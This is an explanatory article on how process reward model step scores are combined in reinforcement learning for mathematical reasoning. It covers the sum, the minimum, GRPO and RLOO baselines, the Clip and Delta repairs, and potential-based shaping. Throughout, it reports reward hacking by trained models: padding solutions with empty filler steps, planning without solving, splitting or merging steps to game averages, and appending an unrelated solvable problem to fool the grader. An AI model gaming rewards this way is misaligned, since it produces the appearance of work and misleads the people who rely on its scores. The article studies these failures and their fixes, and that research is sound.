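# Combining step scores in reinforcement learning for reasoning: the sum and the minimum

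## How do scores for single reasoning steps become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by rewarding its attempts at problems and adjusting the model to make higher-reward attempts more likely. In mathematics, the reward usually depends only on the final answer. A process reward model (PRM) can provide a more detailed reward. This second model takes the problem and a partial solution and gives the latest step a number, called the step score. A solution therefore has many scores, but the training algorithm can maximise only one quantity, so researchers have to choose a rule for combining them.

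Standard reinforcement learning adds up the step scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) reported that training on the sum taught models to raise their total score without solving the problem. They proposed a method called PURE, which uses the lowest step score instead. Comparing the two rules requires a few concepts, most of them older than language models.

### A solution as a series of decisions

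Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5. It writes the five steps below, and a PRM scores each one from −1 to 1, with negative scores for steps that look wrong.

| Step | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 50 multiples of 2. | 0.8 |
| 2 | There are 20 multiples of 5. | 0.7 |
| 3 | The numbers divisible by both are the multiples of 7, and there are 14 of them. | −0.6 |
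| 4 | To avoid counting those twice, take 50 + 20 − 14. | 0.5 |
| 5 | The answer is 56. | 0.4 |

Step 3 is wrong. Ten numbers are divisible by both, the multiples of 10, so the answer should be 60. Steps 4 and 5 have positive scores because they follow correctly from the incorrect count.

Cheng and colleagues treat writing such a solution as a decision process with one decision per step. The *state* $s_t$ is the problem plus the earlier steps. The *action* $a_t$ is the next step, which the model samples, and the PRM then returns a score $r_t$ for that step in that state. The new state is the old one with the step appended, so the only randomness is in the model's sampling.

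What counts as a step is a convention. Cheng and colleagues start a new step wherever the model leaves a blank line, and a different rule would give the same solution a different number of scores.

### Checking the answer and scoring the steps

A verifiable reward needs no PRM. A program compares the final answer with a known one and, in the setup of Cheng and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This takes little compute wherever a known answer exists, and it bases training on whether the model gets the problem right. But the reward is a single number for the whole solution, so in the solution above, the two correct opening steps receive the same 0 as the mistake in step 3.

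Working out which step deserves the blame is the *credit assignment problem*. Marvin Minsky, whom Cheng and colleagues quote, described it as how to "distribute the credit of success among the multitude of decisions involved". A person can do this by eye for five steps, but real solutions are much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, gives solution lengths of about 500 tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time) for easy school mathematics and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged about 23,000 tokens on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition. One bit of feedback on 23,000 decisions is very little, so a model may need a great many attempts to distinguish the steps that affect the result from those that don't.

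Step scores give feedback on each step of the reasoning. In the example, the PRM marks step 3 as wrong and still gives steps 1 and 2 credit. However, the PRM has to learn to score steps from labels, which people write by hand or software estimates by sampling many continuations, and both methods are expensive. A PRM can also make errors that comparison with a known answer mostly avoids, and a model in training may learn to exploit them.

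Early evidence suggests that scoring each step helps. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced one of the algorithms below, compared step scores with a single score for the whole answer. Step scores did better on two benchmarks for a small model of 1.3 billion parameters. The step scores were summed in that comparison, so summing can work in at least some cases.

### Return, value, baseline and advantage

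The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the *return* of a step as the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Language-model training usually uses $\gamma = 1$, which means no discounting. The five steps of the example then have returns of 1.8, 1.0, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4. Step 3's return of 0.3 is the sum of its own reward, −0.6, and the later rewards, 0.5 and 0.4. Earlier rewards are excluded because a step cannot influence what came before it.

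The return is defined as a sum of rewards, so nobody had to choose the sum specifically for reasoning models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) also defines the objective for step-level rewards as the expected total over all steps. Anyone who plugs a PRM into ordinary reinforcement learning code sums the step scores by default.

Whether a return is good depends on what the model usually collects from that point. A return of 0.3 is good if the model usually collects nothing, and poor if it usually collects 1.2. The *value* of a state is the average return the model collects from there. The *advantage* is the return minus a *baseline*, which is either the value or a rougher estimate of the expected return.

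The advantage drives the update. Write $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, writes step $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $J(\theta)$ for the expected return of a whole solution. The policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

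The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change to the parameters that would make this step more likely. The update multiplies it by the advantage $A_t$, so the sign of $A_t$ determines whether the step becomes more or less likely, and its magnitude determines the size of the update.

If the model usually collects 1.2 from step 3 onward, the advantage is 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9, and the update makes the mistake less likely. If the model usually collects only 0.1, the advantage is 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, and the update makes the mistake more likely.

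Subtracting a baseline from each return does not change the gradient estimate on average, provided the baseline depends only on the state and not on the step the model chose. The probabilities of all possible next steps must add up to one, so an equal push on every one of them cancels out. If the baseline is a sensible estimate of the expected return, it also makes the gradient estimates less noisy. Training computes these estimates from a small number of sampled solutions, so they vary, most of all when rewards are rare and either 0 or 1.

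### Other answers as a baseline

Where does the expectation come from? PPO (proximal policy optimization), for years the usual algorithm, trains an additional model to predict the value at every token. That is costly: Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, count up to four models in memory at once. Their alternative is to sample several answers to the same problem and let them serve as one another's baseline. The method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out or RLOO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. For $K$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$,

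$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j .$$

Suppose the model answers a problem four times and gets it right once, earning a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, the mean reward of the other three answers. The right answer's advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong answer's is 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33. Leaving an answer's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, because the baseline then does not depend on that answer.

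Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)} .$$

For the same four answers, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Without the division by the standard deviation, the two methods would differ only by a constant factor. The division gives more weight to groups in which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. In a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, a single right answer has an advantage of about 7.9, while a right answer in a group that is half right has an advantage of 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a bias towards questions on which the answers'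 scores hardly vary, but a problem that the model solves once in 64 tries may be exactly the kind worth learning from.

Both methods use the group average in place of the value model. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes this average as a Monte Carlo estimate of the value, made from random samples.

When the reward is a single number per answer, both methods give every token of an answer the same advantage. Zhang calls this a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) also notes that if all the sampled answers to a problem earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens when problems are far too hard or far too easy. Step scores can help with both difficulties because they differ within a solution and will usually differ between two solutions that both fail.

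### Attaching a score to a token

The algorithms above update the model token by token, whereas a PRM scores whole steps. The usual fix is to place each step's score on the last token of that step and give every other token a reward of 0. Cheng and colleagues do this, and Pan and colleagues describe the same arrangement. If there is also a verifiable reward, it goes on the last token of the whole solution.

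Without discounting, this bookkeeping does not change the credit. Every token in step 3 has the same return, 0.3, because the sum from any of those tokens to the end includes the same three scores. With discounting, the length of a step would matter. At $\gamma = 0.99$ per token, a score 100 tokens ahead is reduced to about 37 percent of its size. The first words of a wordy step would therefore receive less credit from that step's score than those of a terse one, even if the mathematics were the same.

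GRPO also has a version for step scores. *DeepSeekMath* uses a different baseline, normalising all the step scores in the group by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It still combines scores by addition, giving each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards.

### Five ways to combine the same scores

One can also combine the step scores of a finished solution into a single grade, and different rules give very different grades for the five scores in the example.

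| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Mean | 1.8 ÷ 5 | 0.36 |
| Minimum | lowest of the five | −0.6 |
| Last score | step 5 | 0.4 |
| Product, on a 0–1 scale | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.7 | about 0.08 |

The scores must be between 0 and 1 before they are multiplied, so one first adds 1 to each score and halves the result. Otherwise, the negative scores of two wrong steps would multiply to a positive number.

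This solution scores fairly well by the sum, the mean or the last score, but badly by the minimum or the product, and its answer is wrong. The choice of rule can also change how solutions rank. A correct solution with three steps, each scored 0.5, ranks below this one by the sum (1.5 against 1.8) but above it by the minimum (0.5 against −0.6).

That comparison favors the minimum, but each rule has some logic to it. If the scores were independent probabilities that each step is right, their product would be the probability that the whole solution is right. But the product shrinks with length, so a solution of twenty steps scored 0.9 each gets 0.12, hardly better than the faulty one. The mean corrects for length, but a fatal error barely lowers the mean of a long solution. Using the last score makes sense if it reflects all the earlier steps, which it did not in the example. The minimum depends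 only on the weakest step, so a solution with one mistake can get the same score as a solution with four.

People who use a PRM to pick the best of several finished solutions mostly score each one by its minimum step score, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Picking is easier than training because the solutions are fixed and the rule only has to rank them. In training, the model changes what it writes in response to the score, so it can learn shortcuts that raise the score, such as adding easy steps to increase a sum. A rule that ranks finished solutions well could therefore still be a poor training objective. Which rule produces a model that solves problems when training maximises the score?

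## Why does adding up step scores go wrong?

A model trained on the sum of its step scores can change the number of steps as well as the score of each one. In a game that always lasts forty moves, adding 1 to the reward for every move doesn't change which strategy is best. But a written solution has no fixed length, so adding 1 to every step's score can make a long, aimless solution score higher than a short, correct one.

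### Where zero lies on the scale

Suppose a constant $b$ is added to every step score. The total for a solution with $n$ steps becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} (r_t + b) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t + nb .$$

Adding a constant $b$ to every step score adds $nb$ to the sum for a solution with $n$ steps, so a positive $b$ favors long solutions and a negative $b$ favors short ones. The mean and the minimum both shift by $b$ regardless of length, so neither ranking of solutions changes.

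PRMs use different scales, and the scale can determine whether an extra step raises or lowers the sum. Suppose a PRM scores a filler step, such as "Let us now continue with the problem", at −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The equivalent score on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.3. Adding ten such steps to the counting example would lower its sum from 1.8 to −2.2 on the first scale but raise it from 3.4 to 6.4 on the second.

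If every score is negative, the sum favors shorter solutions instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the reward for a step as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) uses $\log(1 - h)$, where $h$ is the probability that the step turns a so far correct solution into one that no longer reaches the right answer. The sum of these logarithms is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution succeeds. But the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an extra step can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. Twenty careful steps with a probability of 0.9 each add up to −2.11, while a one-line guess with a probability of 0.2 gets a higher score of −1.61.

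A model can respond by reasoning less, or by putting the same text into fewer steps. The strength of this pressure depends on the PRM. A routine step with a probability of 0.999 lowers the sum by only 0.001, while leaving out a necessary step may greatly lower the probability that the PRM assigns to the next one. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on their version of these scores and reported stable improvement, so negative scores do not always lead to a collapse in length.

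### What discounting changes

Cheng and colleagues point out that the range of a summed return grows with the number of steps. With scores between −1 and 1, a solution of $n$ steps can have any return from $-n$ to $n$. A discount factor below 1 puts a ceiling on this. If every step scores $c$, an endless solution has a return of

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma} .$$

Filler steps scored 0.12 each can then add a total of at most 1.2 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and at most 12 at $\gamma = 0.99$. But one more filler step at the end still raises the total.

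Filler in the middle of a solution has a cost under discounting, because it delays everything after it. Let $G$ be the return from some point onwards. Inserting a filler step with score $c$ at that point changes the return to $c + \gamma G$, which is an improvement if

$$c > (1-\gamma)\,G .$$

A filler step raises the return if it scores above the break-even score, which is 0 without discounting. If only a reward of 5 for the right answer remains, the break-even score is 0.5 at $\gamma = 0.9$ but 0.05 at $\gamma = 0.99$. After the answer, nothing remains, so any positive score raises the return. If the rest of the solution will score −1, the break-even score at $\gamma = 0.9$ is −0.1, so the model can raise its return by delaying the bad part with filler that the PRM scores slightly below 0.

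Strong discounting also weakens the signal that step scores are meant to provide. At $\gamma = 0.9$ per step, a mistake twenty steps later has only 12 percent of its undiscounted weight. The usual setting of $\gamma = 1$ gives no protection against padding.

### Padding in a trained model

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed diagnosis in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The reward was the sum of the step scores plus a success reward for the right final answer. A right answer earned 5 and each step at most 1, so six steps scored 0.9 each were worth more than solving the problem.

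The table shows accuracy on MATH when the model always picks its most likely next token. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

| Reward in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 |
| Success reward only | 30.58 |
| Success reward and one learned score for the whole solution | 30.57 |
| Success reward and summed step scores, after epoch 1 | 11.16 |
| Success reward and normalised step scores, after epoch 2 | 29.66 |
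| Success reward and normalised step scores, after epoch 5 | 12.36 |

Training with summed step scores made the model far worse. Training with a single learned score for the whole solution made almost no difference, so using a learned reward does not by itself explain the damage. In the step-score run, solutions became much longer and had more steps.

In one sample, the model was asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It began with steps such as "Understand pattern." (scored 0.98), "Establish formula." (0.96) and "Solve." (0.93), without giving a formula or solving anything. Later steps were just an emoji (0.20) or single words such as "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13). The return was 146.42. Each step can score at most 1 and a right answer adds only 5, so the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

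The PRM gave the later filler steps low scores, all below 0.5, but each one still raised the sum because scores ran from 0 to 1. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would have made these steps lower the sum. It would not have stopped the opening steps from raising it, because they scored above 0.9 despite containing no mathematics.

The training labels probably explain part of this. To label a step, Gao and colleagues had a larger model continue the solution from that step eight times, and they labelled the step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A capable model can still reach the right answer after an empty step if the earlier steps are sound, so the empty step would often get the same label as a useful one.

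They also tested the reward separately from the training. They took finished solutions, appended empty steps such as "Step done." or repeated a step from the middle, and compared the returns with those of the originals. The padded versions had far higher returns. Subtracting a constant penalty for each step did not remove the advantage.

Normalising the step scores only delayed the problem. Normalisation places zero near the group's average score, so the model still gains reward each time it repeats a kind of step that scores above average. Accuracy fell sharply from the third epoch. A run that stopped after two epochs would have shown little harm, which may help explain why *DeepSeekMath* reported gains from normalised and summed scores. Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes, Clip and Delta, which alter the scores so that padding can no longer raise the total without limit.

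Zhang and colleagues later saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model specialised in mathematics. They trained it once with scores from an ordinary PRM and once with scores from a PRM that learns to rank steps against one another. In both runs, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the outputs became long and almost entirely repetitive.

More accurate step scores would solve only part of the problem. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the severe reward hacking with PRMs to noisy scores, which may in turn result from too few step-level labels. Better scores would help with steps like "nothing". But if a model writes "There are 50 multiples of 2" thirty times, the statement is true each time, so a PRM that judges only whether a step is correct would be right to give it a high score each time.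 More accurate correctness labels would not stop the sum from growing.

### Mistakes that later steps outweigh

A sum also lets good steps make up for bad ones. In the counting example, the wrong third step still has a return of +0.3, because the scores of the two steps after it outweigh its own score of −0.6.

A positive return does not necessarily mean that training will reinforce the mistake. If the model had written a correct third step with a score of 0.8 and then continued with the same scores, the return would have been 1.7 instead of 0.3. Given enough samples of both, the baseline would lie between these two returns, so the mistake would become less likely.

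Adding up step scores goes wrong when the mistake leads to more steps. Suppose that after the wrong count the model writes four more steps scored 0.5 each, while after the correct count it immediately gives the answer, which scores 0.4. The return of the wrong step is −0.6 + 2.0 = 1.4, and that of the correct step is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, so the sum favors the mistake. Little more than one step scored 0.5 is enough to offset the error's −0.6.

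Padding makes this worse, because every earlier step gets credit for it. If the model repeats step 1 four times at the end of the solution and each copy scores 0.8, the return of step 3 rises from 0.3 to 3.5. The return of every other original step also rises by 3.2, so the update does little to single out the wrong step.

How much later steps can compensate for an error depends on how the PRM scores the steps that build on it. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a language model label steps for PRM training. Their instructions to the model include an example in which a student miscalculates a power. The example marks that step and the next two as incorrect, although the later two only carry the wrong number forward and the last one rounds correctly. A PRM that learned this convention would also give low scores to steps 4 and 5 of the counting example, leaving nothing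 to offset the mistake.

### Thinking without solving

Adding up step scores can also change what kind of steps a model writes. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a solution from one of their training runs, where the problem was about rotating one complex number around another. They call the first three steps thinking, and the other six carry out the solution. With no discount and no baseline, the scores and returns are as follows.

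| Step | Kind | Score | Summed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 |

All three thinking steps have positive returns, so the update makes them more likely. All six solving steps have negative returns and become less likely, including steps 4 and 6, which the PRM rated highly. Thinking steps score well because a statement of what to do next is hard to get wrong. They also come first, so their returns include the high scores of any thinking steps that follow.

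A single baseline for the whole solution would not correct this. The average of the nine returns is about 0.12, and subtracting it leaves every sign in the table unchanged. A value model could do better if it had learned to predict high returns early in a solution and low ones later, because each step would then be credited only for the difference between its return and the usual return at that point.

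However, no baseline removes the underlying incentive. The three thinking steps add up to 2.71 and the six solving steps to −0.17, so a model that stopped after step 3, leaving out the solution, would get 2.71 instead of 2.54. On a problem the model can solve, the solving steps would increase the sum, but so would more thinking steps, with less risk of an error.

The models that Cheng and colleagues trained on summed scores learned this behaviour, which they call "only thinking, not solving". In one of their examples, the problem asks for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which is 12. The model wrote seven steps with headings, in which it proposed rewriting the terms with trigonometric identities, combining the constants and looking for relationships between the angles. In the last step, it said that adding the results would give the final value. It never substituted a number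 or gave an answer.

The sum rewards any pattern the PRM scores highly, whether or not it contributes to an answer. Learning such a pattern can be helpful. Cheng and colleagues note that models reason better when they learn the pattern of going back to check earlier work.

### Why averaging is not a cure

Dividing the sum by the number of steps limits the gain from padding, because the mean cannot exceed the highest step score. But the mean still rises whenever the model adds a step that scores above the current mean. Repeating step 1 of the counting example five times raises the mean from 0.36 to 0.58, even though the solution still contains the mistake. In their tests with edited solutions, Gao and colleagues found that repeating the final sentence enough times gave the padded solution a higher mean than the original.

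Something similar happened outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques of answers. The critiques are compared with human ones using an F1 score, which balances the share of human points that the model covers against the share of the model's points that match a human one. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques at great length, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The repetition may have raised the process reward because repeating a matching point increases the share of the model's points that match.

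Rahman and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on averages. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 solutions to each problem. Their generative PRM writes out a judgement of each step as correct or incorrect, then judges the whole solution. They tried several ways of turning these judgements into a reward, and different designs failed in different ways.

One design gave 60 percent of the weight to the verdict and 40 percent to the fraction of steps that the PRM marked correct. The model learned to split simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, reaching the same answer of 70. The later solution used separate steps to remark that a symbol represents a number and that a condition needs checking. This design had the lowest test accuracy of the four designs compared.

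Even a small gain from splitting steps can become a large advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With one faulty step, a solution of 19 steps gets 0.4 × 18/19 ≈ 0.379 from the step fraction, and a solution of 39 steps gets 0.4 × 38/39 ≈ 0.390. If the PRM rejects all 16 solutions in a group, and half of them have 19 steps and half have 39, this difference of about 0.01 becomes an advantage of −1 for the short solutions and +1 for the long ones. That gap is as large as the one between right and wrong answers in a group where half the answers are right.

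The number of steps also grew under Selective Advantage, which doesn't use an average. It gives every step in a solution the same advantage, based on the verdict. If that advantage is negative, it is then set to zero on steps the PRM marks correct, and if it is positive, on steps the PRM marks incorrect. Rahman and colleagues found that their PRM missed most errors in long solutions. By the formula, a long failed solution would then lose probability on only a few steps, while a long accepted one would gain on nearly all of them.

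A third design led the model to put its entire solution into a single step. This reward, which Rahman and colleagues took from earlier work, gives each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in its solution. A flawless solution therefore totals 1 at any length, but these totals become unequal because the method standardises the scores across all the steps in the group before adding them up. In a group of fifteen flawless ten-step solutions and one flawless one-step solution, the mean over all 151 steps is about 0.106. Each step of a long solution scores 0.1, slightly below the mean, while the single step scores 1. After standardising and adding, the one-step solution has a step advantage of about 12.2, and the first step of each long solution has about −0.8. This part has a weight of only 20 percent in the final advantage, but the difference is still large.

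Rahman and colleagues observed another failure with a reward based only on the PRM's verdict. The model would fail to solve the given problem, then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case it gave a wrong answer to a question about walking speeds, then multiplied a matrix by −1/2. The PRM judged the appended problem and gave the response a perfect score. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum while accuracy on the test problems fell to almost zero. The cause was the lack of a format check, not averaging, since the reward included no step scores. Training became stable once the reward required a single final answer with nothing after it.

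## Can a sum of step scores be made safe?

One response to padding is to keep the sum and change what goes into it. A repaired sum works with existing training code and uses every step score, not just the lowest. Some repairs transform the scores before summing them, and others limit when training uses the scores.

### Clip and Delta

Clip, one of the two repairs from Gao and colleagues, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

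$$r'_t = \min(r_t - \eta,\ 0).$$

A step that scores above the threshold adds nothing to the total, and a step that scores below it subtracts the difference. The total therefore can't exceed 0, however much filler the model adds.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's own score. For a solution of $n$ steps,

$$r'_t = \begin{cases} r_t - r_{t+1} & \text{if } t < n-1 \\ r_t & \text{if } t = n-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } t = n. \end{cases}$$

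The last step gets no process reward because the verifiable reward already covers it. From any earlier step onwards, the rewards form a telescoping sum, in which neighbouring terms cancel:

$$(r_t - r_{t+1}) + (r_{t+1} - r_{t+2}) + \dots + (r_{n-2} - r_{n-1}) + r_{n-1} = r_t .$$

The return of a step is therefore its own score plus the reward for the final answer. Gao and colleagues also combine the two rules, applying Clip first. The table shows the returns for the counting example with a threshold of 0.5. The final answer in this example is wrong, so its reward is zero.

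| Step | Score | Plain sum | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | 0.3 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Under Clip, steps 4 and 5 can no longer make up for the mistake in step 3. But steps 1 and 2 get the same return as step 3, because their returns include the rewards of all later steps. When both rules are used together, only step 3 has a nonzero return.

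Clip stops padding from raising the total and stops good steps from offsetting bad ones. But each additional step can then only lower the total or leave it unchanged, so Clip favors short solutions. In the complex-number problem from Cheng and colleagues, the three thinking steps would all get 0 at this threshold, while the six solving steps would add up to −3.77. Stopping after the plan beat finishing by 0.17 under the plain sum and would beat it by 3.77 under Clip. Only the reward for a right answer can counteract this. If that reward were 5, a model facing the same penalty would need a success probability above 75 percent to gain from finishing.

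Delta removes the effect of length, since a step's return no longer depends on how many steps follow or how well they score. However, the update no longer optimizes the total reward. The reward of step 2 is its own score minus the score of step 3, so step 3 affects an earlier reward that its own return leaves out. If training counted this effect, the score of step 3 would cancel out. Because training ignores it, the update favors steps with high scores, just as if the step scores had a discount factor of 0. A model can therefore still learn to prefer a safe planning step to a risky calculation, and again only the reward for the final answer counteracts this preference.

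A model can also avoid the PRM by writing the whole solution as a single step, which gets no process reward under Delta. With Clip applied first, the process total can't exceed 0, so the model loses no process reward by doing this. Rahman and colleagues saw their model merge its steps in this way under a different reward.

### What the repairs achieved in training

Clip and Delta each prevented the collapse that plain summed scores had caused in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. The model's accuracy on MATH reached 30.30 percent with Clip, 30.68 percent with Delta and 31.44 percent with both, compared with 30.58 percent when trained on the success reward alone. Most of the improvement over plain summed scores therefore came from preventing the collapse.

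Gao and colleagues then trained six models with both rules. The table shows accuracy on MATH in percent. Greedy accuracy is measured when the model always picks its most likely token, and sampled accuracy when it draws tokens according to their probabilities.

| Model | Greedy, success reward only | Greedy, with Clip and Delta | Sampled, success reward only | Sampled, with Clip and Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
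| Qwen2-1.5B | 30.58 | 31.44 | 27.05 | 28.20 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 70.26 | 70.94 | 66.29 | 68.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.34 | 76.78 | 74.22 | 74.63 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.14 | 60.54 | 56.39 | 58.17 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 76.42 | 76.00 | 73.12 | 74.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.16 | 83.38 | 79.95 | 81.22 |

Step scores raised greedy accuracy by 0.4 points on average, but lowered it for one of the six models. They raised sampled accuracy for all six, by 1.2 points on average. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, the gains in sampled accuracy ranged from 0 to 0.8 points.

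Gao and colleagues also measured the share of MATH problems for which a model finds at least one right answer in sixteen attempts. That share changed by less than half a point for every model. The step scores may therefore have helped the models answer correctly more often on problems they could already solve, without helping them solve many new ones.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Delta's cancellation resembles an older idea from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which studies what extra rewards can guide a learner without changing which behaviour is best.

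Carelessly chosen extra rewards can change which policy is optimal. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every move and earns 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, a bonus of 3 is added for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so riding back and forth long enough earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a real case in 1998. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away, and it circled the starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

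The remedy is to give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and to make the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the potential rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, a move back costs the bicycle the 3 it gained by moving forward. Without discounting, the extra rewards over a whole solution telescope to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_{n+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

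If the potential of the end state is 0, this total is $-\Phi(s_1)$ for every solution to the same problem, so the extra reward cannot change which solution is best.

The guarantee requires a fixed potential that depends only on the state. Without discounting, every attempt must also end eventually, and the end state must have a potential of 0. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other form of extra reward may make a worse policy optimal without further assumptions about the decision process.

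For written solutions, the only condition that restricts the step scores is that the potential must be 0 at the end state. Unlike a bicycle, which can return to the same place, a solution never returns to an earlier state, because the state includes all the text so far. Any step scores can therefore be written as differences of a potential by using the running total of the scores as the potential. Filler steps raise that potential. An ordinary sum of step scores lacks only a final deduction that brings the potential back to 0 and cancels everything the steps have earned.

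Potential-based rewards are safe, but with a baseline equal to the value, they also leave every step's advantage unchanged. They lower the expected return from a state by $\Phi(s)$, whichever step the model takes next, and the baseline removes that shift. Suppose the potential in the counting example is the latest step score, with 0 at the start and end. The extra rewards from step 3 onwards then add up to −0.7, the negative of step 2's score, and would do so even if step 3 were correct.

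Delta subtracts the next score, whereas potential-based shaping subtracts the previous one. This lets a step's own score affect its update, but Delta loses the guarantee that shaping provides.

Shaping can still speed up algorithms that learn values. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that uses the potential as its initial value estimates. A good potential therefore has the same effect as starting with better estimates. GRPO and RLOO don't learn value estimates, so they don't get this benefit.

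### Rewarding progress

A PRM can also score how much a step helps, which may be more useful than scoring whether it is correct. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) proposes process advantage verifiers, which estimate how much a step changes the probability that a second model, the *prover*, would reach the right answer if it took over the solution.

Suppose a prover has a 0.70 chance of solving the counting problem at the start. The chance rises to 0.75 and 0.80 after the first two steps, falls to 0.10 after the wrong count in step 3, stays at 0.10 after step 4 and drops to 0 after the wrong answer. The progress scores are 0.05, 0.05, −0.70, 0 and −0.10. Repeating the first step would earn nothing, because the prover already has that fact.

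These scores are also differences of a potential, the prover's chance of success. They add up to the final result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the starting chance, so the sum ranks solutions exactly as the answer check does, and padding cannot raise it. But the sum gives little information about individual steps, so Setlur and colleagues credit each step with its own progress, in addition to the reward for the final answer.

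If the prover were the model in training, a step's progress would be its true advantage for the final answer. Estimating that advantage directly could reduce noise but would not change the aim of training. A different prover does change the aim, because a step can help the prover without helping the model. One reason to accept this is that a weak model fails from nearly every state, so its chance of success barely rises even after a good step. A prover can also be too strong, in which case it recovers from most mistakes and its chance of success barely falls after a bad step.

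*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that act in simulated households and online shops. It gives each observation a potential equal to the average return of all visits to it in a group of attempts. An action earns credit if it leads to an observation with a higher potential, so opening the right cabinet can earn credit even in an attempt that later fails. Zheng and colleagues note that their signal lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. The signal also depends on attempts reaching exactly the same observation, which is unlikely in free-form mathematical text.

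### Step rewards learned from final answers

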